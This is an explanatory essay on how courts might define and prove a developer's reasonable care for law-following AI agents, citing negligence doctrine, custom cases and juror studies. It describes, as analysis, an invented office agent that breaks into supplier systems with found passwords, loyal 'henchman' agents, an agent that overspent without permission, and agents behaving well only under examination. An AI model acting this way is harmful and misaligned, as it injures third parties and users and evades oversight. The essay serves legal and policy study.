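# Defining and Proving Reasonable Care in the Design of Law-Following AI Agents

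## What a duty of reasonable care would ask of an AI developer

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision by taking actions such as logging in to an account, sending a message or making a payment. An agent with the same computer access as a person can also commit fraud, harass people and break into private systems. In 2025 a group of legal scholars argued that agents should be designed to obey the law. One form of their proposal would give the developer, the firm that trains and builds the agent, a duty to take reasonable care that the agent obeys the law.

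Reasonable care is a standard from the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries. It means taking the precautions that a reasonable person or firm would take in the circumstances, whatever the defendant believed. Courts have applied it for centuries to people who drive, build or treat the sick, but they have almost no experience applying it to people who train AI agents. The scholars who proposed the duty did not specify what it would require.

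### Law-following AI and its four sample duties

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. For most businesses, the illegal means are the bigger worry. Few customers will tell an office agent to commit a crime, but an agent asked for a supplier's latest prices might break into the supplier's server to get them.

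The authors call the opposite of a law-following AI an "AI henchman". A henchman is loyal to its principal, the person it acts for, and obeys the law only when breaking it would do the principal more harm than good. The authors compare it to a drug smuggler who drives carefully so that the police won't stop him. They expect a healthy market for henchmen, since every legal constraint on an agent rules out something a customer might want done.

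They do not want agents to obey every law perfectly. They care most about central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs, for which a victim can sue), and they leave open whether an agent may sometimes do something it judges might be illegal. It is also unclear whether an agent can break the law at all, because legal duties fall on persons and an agent is not one. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's shorter piece, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), compares demanding that AIs follow the law, as things stand, to demanding that cows follow it. It proposes making agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the simpler route of designing agents to avoid anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. That is probably enough for a duty on developers, since the defendant would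 be a company rather than the agent.

Towards the end of their article O'Keefe and colleagues offer four sample duties, one for each stage of an agent's life:

1. Anyone who develops an agent must take "reasonable care to ensure that such AI agent is law following".
2. Nobody may knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following, apart from some exceptions that the authors leave blank.
3. Anyone who deploys an agent (here, roughly, makes it available for others to use) is strictly liable if it is not law-following.
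4. Anyone who knowingly uses an agent that is not law-following is liable.

The duties on possession and use depend on what the person knew, while the duty on deployment applies regardless of knowledge or care. Only the developer's duty depends on how well someone did their work, and the paper does not specify what standard that work must meet. Its footnotes cite the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Under the quoted provision, an actor ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care when its conduct creates a risk of physical harm. This establishes when the duty exists, but not what a developer must do to meet it.

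"Law following" is equally open to interpretation. The authors expect that even a law-following agent will sometimes have to break the law, and they aim their duties at henchmen more than at every illegal act. A developer would therefore have to work out how reliably the agent must obey and how much effort the developer must put into achieving that. The authors also raise the possibility that developing or deploying a henchman would automatically count as a failure of care. A court would then not need to examine the developer's precautions, but it would have to decide which agents are henchmen, which would be hard for a mostly obedient agent that occasionally breaks the law.

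### An invented example

Suppose a firm develops an office agent and sells it to businesses. Each business is a deployer in the ordinary sense, because it puts the agent to work on invoices, bookings and correspondence. The agent performs 10 million tasks a year. Once per 100,000 tasks, or 100 times a year, it enters a computer system without authority, for instance by trying a password it found in an old email. The average loss per incident is $40,000. The businesses' instructions are lawful in every case. The firm and all the figures are invented.

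A human clerk who deliberately entered someone else's system without permission could face prosecution. The agent does this in only one of every 100,000 tasks, so it is not obvious whether to call it law-following.

### The four elements of negligence

A victim of one of these intrusions who sued the developer would probably start with negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm through lack of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current US law. The victim would have to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage.

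The victim's financial loss makes damage easy to prove but duty harder, because, as Ramakrishnan points out, negligence law recognises a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, the consumer may have no negligence claim against anybody. The same could be true of many of the losses in the office-agent case. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what the criminal law, or the law of intentional torts, forbids people to do. A legislature could also create a duty by statute, and some current bills already contain duties of care for AI developers. The example assumes a statute like the first sample duty that covers financial loss, so duty is not an obstacle there.

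The claimant must prove both that the intrusion caused the loss and that the developer's carelessness caused the intrusion. The claimant may well be able to prove the first from the agent's logs. Nobody can judge the second without first deciding breach, because it depends on what a careful developer would have done differently.

Breach means failing to take reasonable care, and much risky conduct is not a breach. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI policy, gives the example of driving at night, which is always somewhat dangerous but is negligent only if the driver does something unreasonable, such as speeding down a winding residential road. To decide whether conduct was unreasonable, courts consider how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

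With an AI agent, that comparison is unusually hard to make. The intrusion shows that the agent did something wrong, but not that the developer did. In older software, a programmer wrote the rule that the machine followed, and an expert witness could look for the faulty line of code. A modern model is a vast array of numbers produced by training, which Ramakrishnan describes as largely opaque to human understanding. A court also cannot assume that proper work would have produced a perfectly obedient agent. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that no robust method can guarantee in advance that an agent will follow the law, and O'Keefe and his co-authors do not claim that one exists. A careful developer would therefore have had some intrusions as well. The claimant has to show that a careful developer would have prevented this one, and most of the records that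 could show it belong to the defendant.

Ramakrishnan calls a version of this the "proof-of-breach problem". Where a model has behaved outrageously, he expects the victim to find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. But he worries that the expense and uncertainty of finding it lower the value of a settlement and may stop some people from suing. That worry seems more serious for the office agent than for the suicide and homicide cases he has in mind, because expert evidence about how a company trained a model could easily cost more than a $40,000 loss.

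The judgement also comes late, and from people who do not work in the field. Fathom points to the difficulty facing a juror who must decide whether a company chose sensible tests and safeguards ten years earlier. By then the technology has changed so much that other developers may learn very little from the verdict. In the meantime, they have no official standard to follow. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes American law on the point as "reasonable care without a federal benchmark".

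### Strict liability, a flat ban and approval before release

A legislature could avoid the question of breach by adopting strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. The maker of the office agent would then pay for all 100 intrusions, whereas under negligence it would pay only for those that reasonable care would have prevented.

Strict liability spares victims from having to reconstruct how a model was trained. It also gives the developer a reason to adopt any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions that no outsider would think of, and to ask whether the agent should be doing certain kinds of task at all. According to Ramakrishnan, most legal scholars who have written about AI have considered negligence a poor fit and preferred strict liability or a similar rule. His main reply is that a developer may hold back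 useful abilities if it pays for all the harm a model does while many of the people who benefit never pay for it. For example, an office agent that could not log in to anything would cause no intrusions but would be useless for most office work.

The strength of this reply depends on the product. It is persuasive when the developer gives the model away or the model defends hospitals against hackers. It looks weaker for a paid office agent, because the firm can add the cost of the intrusions to the agent's price and see whether customers still want it.

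Doctrines related to strict liability also have gaps. Products liability, which is partly strict, may not apply to software, because no American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if it does apply, Ramakrishnan notes, it would not cover many harms from stolen models or models that a developer uses only in-house. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's torts, but it is doubtful that an AI agent can commit a tort. The third sample duty is a hybrid, in which the deployer's care is irrelevant but somebody must still show that the agent is not law-following.

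A flat ban on illegal outcomes would go further than a duty of reasonable care. The developer would be in violation at the first intrusion, even if no one lost money, and a court could order it to stop instead of only making it pay. Because no one knows how to reduce the rate of illegal acts to zero, the developer's only safe course would be to withdraw the agent or make it refuse anything doubtful, which would lead it to refuse lawful tasks as well (over-refusal). O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for perfect compliance, partly because it is often hard to predict how a law applies in a given case. A ban would also face a political objection. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) points out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. That objection is weaker for serious crimes such as hacking a server, so a ban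 confined to serious crimes would be easier to defend than a ban on every illegal act.

Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must satisfy an authority that the agent is law-following before anyone can use it, perhaps by reaching a minimum test score. For private firms, O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this could hold back innovation and intrude on personal liberty, and they suggest lighter rules, such as a requirement to disclose test results or write a risk-management plan. Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent may behave well under examination and badly once oversight weakens, which she calls "performative compliance". Approval and a duty of care can coexist, as they do for drivers, who need a licence and must still pay damages if they carelessly run someone over.

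### Why the authors do not rely on lawsuits alone

O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that liability after the event is enough. Illegal acts by a capable agent may be hard to detect, especially if the agent conceals them. Causation may be hard to prove. A company may have too little money to pay for the damage, so the threat of a judgment does not deter it. If a developer is insured, it feels the threat only through its premiums and its insurer's conditions. Lawfare reports doubts at the workshop that this pressure works, since insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have led companies to improve their security much.

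The paper's strongest case is about government. In it, a prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine to save his eyesight. The warden, annoyed by a disrespectful remark, forges a note from the prison doctor, and the pharmacy stops the medicine. The prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil-rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages, even if the state itself is immune from suit. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner cannot sue it, because the statute applies only to a "person". The state has no damages to cover on the warden's behalf, and its own immunity still protects it. A claim against the medical staff also fails because they did not know the note was false, so the prisoner has no remedy.

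A human official might also have refused to forge the note, out of conscience or fear of prison. An agent built only for loyalty has neither restraint. Lawfare reports that the workshop's participants disagreed widely about how well liability would work against private companies, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore propose that Congress make funding conditional on an agency proving that its agents are law-following before it deploys them.

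The two authors have no strong opinion on agents in private hands, and they think lawsuits and ordinary law enforcement can probably do a good deal. The office agent is in private hands, so much depends on what a court would accept as reasonable care. Relying on lawsuits has another drawback, which applies fully to private developers. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own models and disclosing what they find. If the maker of the office agent counts the intrusions, a claimant can use the count against it in court, a risk that a competitor avoids by never counting.

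## Whether to judge the agent's act or the developer's work

Suppose the office agent, while collecting a supplier's prices, found a password in an old email and used it to enter the supplier's server. The supplier lost $40,000 and is suing the developer. The court could compare the agent's act with what a careful clerk would have done, or it could examine how the developer trained, tested and released the agent. The answers may differ, because a careful developer's agent may still do something outrageous, and years of good behavior by an agent don't prove that its developer was careful.

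### The case for judging the people

Most proposals on AI liability focus on the system. Under products liability, for instance, a court looks for a defect in the product, and some writers compare AI to a child or a wild animal. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, objects that this focus lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. He wants courts to examine whether the people who designed, tested, released and maintained the system were careful enough.

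*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024), drawing on the legal scholars David Lehr and Paul Ohm, argues that the work of making a model can be examined even if the model itself is a black box. Nobody can detect carelessness by inspecting a trained model's parameters, but its makers can explain to a court why they chose its network structure, learning algorithm, training data and tests. The supplier could ask whether the firm ever tested the agent with a stray password within reach, and what it did after the first intrusions were discovered.

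The firm might argue that the agent used the password on its own. In tort law, this would make the agent an intervening actor, whose conduct breaks the causal link between the defendant and the harm. Choi finds this argument weak because the firm released a volatile system without proper controls, even if nobody could have predicted this intrusion. The exact manner of the harm doesn't matter as long as its general nature was foreseeable.

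California has removed part of that argument by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it "narrow but targeted". It was mainly a response to chatbots. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, but the statute's wording also covers the office agent.

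The defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence under the section, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was also at fault. The claimant must still prove breach. California's basic rule, restated by the California Legislature (2025) in its analysis of the bill, still makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The office agent's maker could therefore argue that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the intrusion, or that the business was careless to leave passwords in its mailbox.

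The exception for foreseeability may partly restore the barred defence. A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but apparently can argue that the agent's action was unforeseeable, and the same evidence could support both arguments. If courts follow Choi and require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, the second argument will rarely help a firm whose agent has already entered other people's systems.

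### The case for judging the agent as well

Chagal-Feferkorn (2021), in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard, modelled on the reasonable person, partly for the sake of consistency. A doctor and a medical algorithm can give a patient the same wrong diagnosis, but tort law has traditionally treated the algorithm as a tool and applied different rules to it. Chagal-Feferkorn thinks this may produce anomalous results. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a related principle from the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

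As Lawfare describes her test, the court considers how reasonably both the AI and its developer behaved, and the more reasonable the AI's behaviour, the less care the court demands of the developer. A sensible clerk might mistakenly log in with a password that the supplier had given the business for a project that ended last month. If the agent had made that mistake, the court would ask less of the developer than if the agent had used a stranger's password from an old email.

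A court can compare an agent's logged action with what clerks do far more easily than it can reconstruct how a firm trained a model. Judging the act might also do less to discourage developers from releasing useful systems, which is one of Chagal-Feferkorn's aims.

It is less clear what a reasonable agent would be. One option is to ask what a reasonable human would have done. A study by Yonathan Arbel, described in Lawfare, found that language models judge reasonableness much as people do. They even share human jurors' bias of giving more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. But a model that judges reasonableness as jurors do might still act unreasonably. The human standard may also be too low, since software can do better than people at many tasks. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would compare an AI's injury rate with that of everyone, human or AI,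 who does the same kind of thing.

The test has another limitation when the duty concerns obeying the law. In the most important cases, the agent plainly broke the law and has earned no leniency, so the court must still judge the developer's work. The first part of the test would matter mainly where the act's legality was doubtful, as with the expired password.

Some critics fear that any attention to the agent's conduct will shield the people behind it. Participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI repeatedly raised this objection to treating agents as legal actors with duties but no rights. Balkin made the point by comparing an algorithm to the golem of legend, a clay servant that a rabbi brings to life, and arguing that people who criticise the algorithm are criticising the rabbi, not the golem.

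O'Keefe and colleagues reply that calling an agent an actor is more accurate because its developer has created and directed a new kind of actor. The developer's responsibility follows from that, and includes an obligation to ensure the agent is law-following. They add that if agents had no duties, people could hand important work to something that owes the public less than a human worker would.

This is a good answer to the fear that the agent would replace its maker as defendant, but not a complete one to Chagal-Feferkorn's version, in which the agent's good behaviour reduces what the developer owes. Under that version, a developer who skipped its tests and got lucky would benefit. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest a safer use of the same material. They would treat an agent's observable traits only as evidence about the humans. Its safety architecture, for instance,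 would stand in for the standard of care. The supplier could then rely on everything in the agent's log, and the firm could not use the agent's good behaviour to excuse poor testing.

### When the agent breaks a safety statute

American tort law has a rule that seems to make negligence easier for the supplier to prove. Normally a jury decides what reasonable care required. But where a statute already fixes the proper conduct, as traffic laws do, an unexcused breach is itself negligent. This rule is called negligence per se, though some states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence or as a presumption. Courts usually require that the statute aim to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and protect people like the claimant. A law against computer intrusion plausibly meets those conditions in the supplier's case, but it is difficult to find somebody who broke it.

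The agent entered the server, not the firm, and the agent is not a legal person. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that it also has no guilty mind. Offences of this kind usually require knowledge or intention, so there may have been an intrusion without anyone committing the offence.

The legal-actor proposal would fill part of this gap by giving the agent duties it could breach. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that a court might supply the mental element by treating the agent as knowing whatever information it received during the task, or by using its written reasoning as evidence of what it intended. They warn that this reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, so a record that shows no unlawful intent is weak evidence that the agent had none.

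Even then, the agent would have committed the violation, and a court would need another rule to hold the developer liable for it. For human workers, that rule is vicarious liability. If a delivery driver runs a red light, the driver is negligent per se and the employer is liable. But the business that uses the office agent looks more like the employer than the developer does. If the rule did apply to the developer, it would in effect impose strict liability.

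The comparison with drivers also has a more basic flaw. It is usually fair to treat failing to stop at a red light as careless because a driver can stop at any given one, but a developer can only make its agent's violations rarer.

A legislature could still impose the result openly. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would have made developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to third parties if the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had an adult human done the same. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have counted certain conduct by a model as a "critical harm" if it would have been a crime for a human. But the developer's duty was to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of such harm, so the model's conduct would not by itself have proved that the developer had been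 careless.

Negligence per se works much better where the developer itself has broken a specific rule. A statute that only demands reasonable care adds nothing, because proving a breach would mean proving negligence anyway. A statute that required agents to get a person's approval before trying a password on someone else's system would give the court a definite rule to apply. Choi thinks government standards for AI safety could serve this purpose if they were useful enough, and that compliance with them would be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care. He is unimpressed by early attempts such as the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment".

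### A list of required features

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes something more specific. Despite its name, the "Reasonable Agent Standard" is a test of how the developer designed the system, and not of how the agent behaved on the day. It has four commitments:

1. Verification gates: before an action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for confirmation.
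2. Epistemic transparency: when someone may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the interface shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. Runtime grounding: during long or sensitive tasks, the system checks that the agent is still doing what the user asked for, perhaps by renewing its permissions or capping its use of tools.
4. Forensic logging: the developer or deployer that controls the logs keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

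In one of Yao's motivating cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A verification gate would have shown him the sponsorship before the agent agreed to it.

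The best argument for the list is that a court can apply it. Judges and juries mostly lack the expertise to assess a model's outputs, but they can find out whether a gate exists from the code, the interface and the logs. If the logs are missing, Yao would let the court draw conclusions against whoever controlled them. That would help the supplier, who has no access to the firm's records.

However, it is easier to check that a feature exists than that it works. Yao observes that coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex already have permission systems, but these guard against technical risks, such as running a command, and may not stop the agent at a point that matters legally. A firm could have a permission check for deleting files but none for using a password the agent finds, and a court would still have to decide whether that was good enough. Yao also accepts that users may approve everything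 out of habit, and that nobody has yet tested the standard against real court outcomes.

Yao's gates leave a more serious gap for a law-following duty, because they mainly protect the user from an agent that goes beyond its instructions. If an employee of the business clicks "yes" when the agent proposes to enter the supplier's server, the gate has worked and the intrusion goes ahead. An AI henchman could pass that part of the standard by asking its boss first. Yao denies that a user's general permission covers acts such as publishing defamatory claims, but suggests that detailed warnings or fresh permission might be enough to make the design acceptable. A statute on law-following agents would also have to require them to refuse illegal orders, and a court can't confirm that an agent reliably does so just by looking for a feature in the code.

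### Which laws, how much risk and whose care

How much the agent's act can prove depends partly on which laws the duty covers. If it covers only serious crimes such as hacking and fraud, it will often be fairly clear from a log that the agent did something forbidden. The more laws the duty covers, the less a violation reveals about the developer. Lawfare notes that automatic compliance could apply rarely enforced rules more aggressively than legislators ever intended. Somebody would also have to decide whether the agent should read statutes by their words or by their purpose. A firm might choose sensibly and still build an agent that reads a statute differently from a court.

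Tort law raises a special problem because much of it consists of reasonableness standards. A court can't decide whether an agent broke one without deciding what reasonable conduct by the agent would have been. So even a court that wanted to judge only the people involved might have to answer Chagal-Feferkorn's question first.

The amount of legal risk the agent is allowed to take also matters. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that checks whether an action carries an "undue risk" of breaking the law, which implies that some risk is acceptable. Suppose, for this point only, that 50,000 of the office agent's 10 million yearly tasks involve a login of uncertain legality, and that each has a 0.2 per cent chance of being an unauthorised entry. If the agent goes ahead every time, it will produce about 100 intrusions a year while working as designed. The decision that matters is the firm's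 decision to let the agent proceed at that level of risk, which a court would miss if it looked at one intrusion alone. A court can ask whether that decision was reasonable.

The business may also be responsible. Yao borrows a test from the law on independent contractors, under which a client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The business asked for the supplier's prices and left the means to the agent. Yao's approach would therefore tend to place responsibility on whoever let the agent log in to outside systems without limits, usually the developer, rather than on the business as a user. But the business is also the deployer, and if it had turned off a confirmation step after a clear warning, it would deserve more of the blame. Choi adds that a developer can more strongly claim the harm was unforeseeable if someone else retrained the model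 and substantially changed its behaviour.

Section 1714.46 does not bar any of these arguments. If a jury assigned a quarter of the fault to the business, the developer would owe the supplier $30,000 of the $40,000, at least in a state where each defendant pays only its own share.

### Ordinary or professional care

A court that decides to judge the developer's work must still choose between the standard of care for most occupations and the one for doctors and lawyers. Choi explains that under the first standard, ordinary reasonable care, an AI modeller must know what a reasonably prudent modeller would know, and ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. The modeller need not adopt research that is not yet well established in practice, but a jury may decide that the whole industry is too careless.

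Under the professional standard, which Choi calls customary care, the jury may not do that. It considers only whether the defendant departed from accepted practice in the field, usually based on expert testimony. Where practitioners disagree, following a respectable minority school is enough. Choi argues that the professional standard is neither higher nor lower, though people often assume it is stricter, because a profession may demand more or less of its members than a jury would.

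He thinks the professional standard suits work that requires judgement because the science is uncertain, sometimes ends badly even when done well, and is something society cannot do without. Doctors lose patients and lawyers lose cases, and a jury that sees only the bad outcome may be too quick to blame them. The office agent's maker could make a similar argument about the agent's 100 intrusions.

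Choi has not settled on one answer for AI. In *AI Malpractice* he doubts that AI modellers qualify for professional care, because he thinks their methods are more uniform than those of ordinary software developers, so experts may come to agree on common standards, and because AI was not yet an essential service. He favours strict liability for now, then ordinary care where experts agree and professional care where they do not. In his other 2024 piece he says that fault should be the starting point and that customary care is arguably the better fit, because practices are changing too fast for a single standard of reasonableness. His point about essential services is the most likely to become outdated as businesses come to depend on agents.

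He also considers two other standards. Utmost care, which the law requires of innkeepers and common carriers, seems to him too vague for a developer to know what to do differently. Fiduciary care would add a duty of loyalty to the user, and he is unsure what that would change in practice. It could even undermine law-following, since a henchman is already loyal. However, some lawyers understand fiduciary duties to include obeying the law.

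Ordinary care seems the better choice for the developer's duty, mainly because of the market for henchmen that O'Keefe and colleagues expect. If most firms ended up selling henchmen, the office agent's maker could call experts from rival firms to testify that everyone builds agents this way. Under the professional standard, the jury would then have to accept the practice as adequate unless it was so obviously unacceptable that no expert was needed to condemn it.

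## Industry custom and the state of the art as measures of care

Under the ordinary care standard, a jury may hear evidence of what the rest of the industry does and still find that practice careless. American lawyers usually trace this rule to a case about two tugboats.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when an easterly gale caught them off the New Jersey coast and two barges sank. The government had broadcast forecasts of strong winds on 8 March. According to LexPlug's case summary *The Tj Hooper*, four other northbound tugs took shelter that evening, partly because of the radio reports. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had no working radios, so their masters never heard the forecast.

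In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a barge owner sued a tug owner, and the trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they carried no radio receivers. Judge Learned Hand upheld the tug owner's liability on appeal. In a passage that Whitney reprints, Hand conceded that tug owners had no general custom of supplying radios. "One line alone did it", and the rest relied on their crews' private sets, which were out of order on these two tugs. But a suitable set cost little, was fairly reliable if maintained, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. Hand wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the courts must in the end say what care requires.

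The custom was easy to reject because radios were on sale and four tugs had just shown how useful they were. The supplier in the office-agent case would have similar evidence if a rival sold an agent with a cheap check that stopped it from using other people's passwords. Without such a rival, Hand's rule would help the supplier much less, because even if a court rejected the industry's practice, the supplier would still have to show what the firm should have done instead.

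### How each side uses custom

A claimant can use custom to show that a precaution was well known and practical. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), the ordinary glass in a New York tenant's shower door shattered and cut him badly. He showed that landlords had been replacing such glass with safety glass for years, and the state's highest court held that a jury could rely on that custom in finding the landlord negligent.

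A defendant can use custom to show that it did what a competent firm would do. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) find in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that courts often tell juries to treat compliance with an industry standard as meaningful but not conclusive evidence of care.

One reason not to treat industry custom as conclusive is that sensible firms can all neglect the same precaution. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, points out that somebody has to pay to find out whether a precaution is worth its cost, and that there may be no single firm or customer with enough reason to do so. For example, if office agents commit one intrusion per 100,000 tasks, a firm would need to run about a million realistic test tasks to see ten intrusions, and its rivals could copy whatever it learned.

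The claimant can also compare the firm's conduct with its own promises. In *Negligence & AI*, a litigator's guide for companies, Och (2026) expects defendants to argue that they followed prevailing practice and that no settled standard existed, and claimants to respond with the company's internal policies and public statements. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Massachusetts case, *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), in which a truck without a working reversing alarm backed into a police officer and killed him. The company's safety policy required the alarm, and the court accepted the breach of that policy as evidence of negligence.

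A policy is still only evidence. Hurwitz and Lu note that to turn a company's voluntary safety programme into a legal duty, a claimant usually has to show that someone relied on the programme or that it increased the risk. Suppose the office agent's maker had announced that its agent never uses a password without permission. The supplier probably never read the announcement, so it could not easily claim to have relied on it. But the announcement would help show that the maker knew about the danger and thought it could be controlled.

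### Why medicine is different

Hurwitz and Lu give two reasons why courts defer to accepted practice in medicine. Judges and jurors lack the knowledge to second-guess a treatment, and doctors generally belong to a licensed profession that disciplines its members and may revoke a careless doctor's licence.

The first reason applies to AI developers at least as strongly as to doctors, but the second does not, because nobody needs a licence to train a model. Hurwitz and Lu think this will make courts less willing to presume that whatever AI companies do is reasonable. They compare AI developers to the sales representatives who advise surgeons on medical devices during operations. The representatives may know more about the device than the surgeon does, but they are not medical professionals, and it's unclear which standard of care suits them.

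Courts have occasionally overruled professional custom even in medicine. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye doctors treated Barbara Helling for years before testing the pressure in her eyes. By then she was 32 and glaucoma had destroyed much of her sight. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington still found the doctors negligent because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and it quoted Hand's opinion in the tugboat case. Few courts elsewhere have followed the decision, and the state legislature passed a statute the next year that was meant to restore the professional standard.

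*Helling* would help the supplier answer a likely defence that intrusions are too rare to worry about. The agent's intrusion rate of one in 100,000 is lower than the rate of glaucoma among people Helling's age, but the agent performs 10 million tasks a year. The comparison is weaker on the burden of the precaution, because eye doctors already had a test that took minutes, whereas the supplier has to find an equivalent.

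### How much custom matters to jurors

Legally, custom is one piece of evidence among others, but jurors may give it more weight. For *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) recruited 99 US residents online and asked each to decide four invented negligence cases. In one, a transport company had not bought chemical trucks with the reinforced sides that would have saved a man from burns in a road accident.

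Jaeger varied two facts. Participants read that either 10 or 90 per cent of companies in the defendant's position would have bought the safer trucks, and that the trucks cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra. At either price, buying them was expected to save society $50,000. Jaeger combined each participant's verdict and confidence rating into a negligence score that ran up to 21.

When 90 per cent would have taken the precaution, the average score was 15.3 and 77 per cent of verdicts were for negligence. When 10 per cent would have, the figures were 10.3 and 49 per cent. Whether the precaution was worth its cost changed the score by only 1.1 points, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Jaeger then repeated the experiment with 111 people and a much wider gap in cost, setting it at either nine times the expected loss or a ninth of it. Cost still had no detectable effect,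 but frequency did, with 77 per cent finding negligence when the precaution was common and 59 per cent when it was rare.

These results should worry a developer that omits a precaution its rivals take. They offer only limited comfort to one that omits a precaution few rivals take, since about half of the participants found negligence even when the precaution was rare. In the first experiment, 42 per cent found negligence when the precaution was both rare and not worth its cost. The participants also decided alone and were given exact percentages, whereas real jurors deliberate and usually hear experts disagree about what the industry does.

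Cost probably matters more than the first experiments suggested. Jaeger's later article, *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), reports five experiments with 1,046 people, who judged defendants more harshly when the precaution cost less than the expected loss it would prevent. Participants also gave extra weight to the size of the risk, and above all to its probability, whether or not the precaution was worthwhile. The maker of the office agent would therefore want to describe the risk as one task in 100,000, while the supplier would want to describe it as 100 intrusions a year.

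Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated Jaeger's first experiment using seven language models as the jurors. He used 99 invented personas, each with details such as age, income, politics and temperament. He presented each case in a fresh session so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. He also ran the experiment without personas, and collected 5,529 usable responses in all.

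When the models were given personas, commonness moved their negligence scores by 9.7 points and cost moved them by 4.4. Commonness had the larger effect among Jaeger's participants and in every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, however, the effect of commonness was about twice as large in the models as in the participants, and the effect of cost was about four times as large. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or that Jaeger's experiment was too small to detect a real effect of cost in people. Jaeger's later results make the second explanation more plausible but do not rule out the first.

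In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared 26 language models with 500 people on 25 questions about quantities, such as how many data breaches a year are reasonable for a technology company. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's, but they varied less and tended to be more favourable to companies. A developer that used a model as a cheap mock jury could easily become too confident in its defence.

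### Whether AI developers have a custom

If jurors care so much about what other firms do, both sides will want to prove what that is. The leading developers share some practices. They write rules for their models, train the models to follow them, and publish test results when they release a new model, often in a document called a system card. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibits the assistant from engaging in illegal activity, including taking illegal actions directly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the conduct of a conscientious professional, who follows relevant laws and stays within what others have authorised.

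A claimant could use these documents against a firm that had no rule about illegal acts, but they are less useful against a firm that has a rule and an agent that sometimes breaks it, because they set no rate of illegal acts that a developer must stay below. A written rule also does not ensure that a precaution works, just as the crews of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had radios on board but nobody had made sure that they worked.

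It's also doubtful whether the habits of so few firms amount to a custom. Hurwitz and Lu raise the question without answering it. They argue that custom deserves respect largely because it reflects what many people have learned over time, and that a new industry has had little time to learn. This is not entirely convincing for software, because an agent that performs 10 million tasks a year can reveal more about its faults in a few months than a tug could in decades. The better objection is that each firm can keep what it learns to itself. If one developer discovers how its agent finds stray passwords and tells nobody, that knowledge does not become part of common practice.

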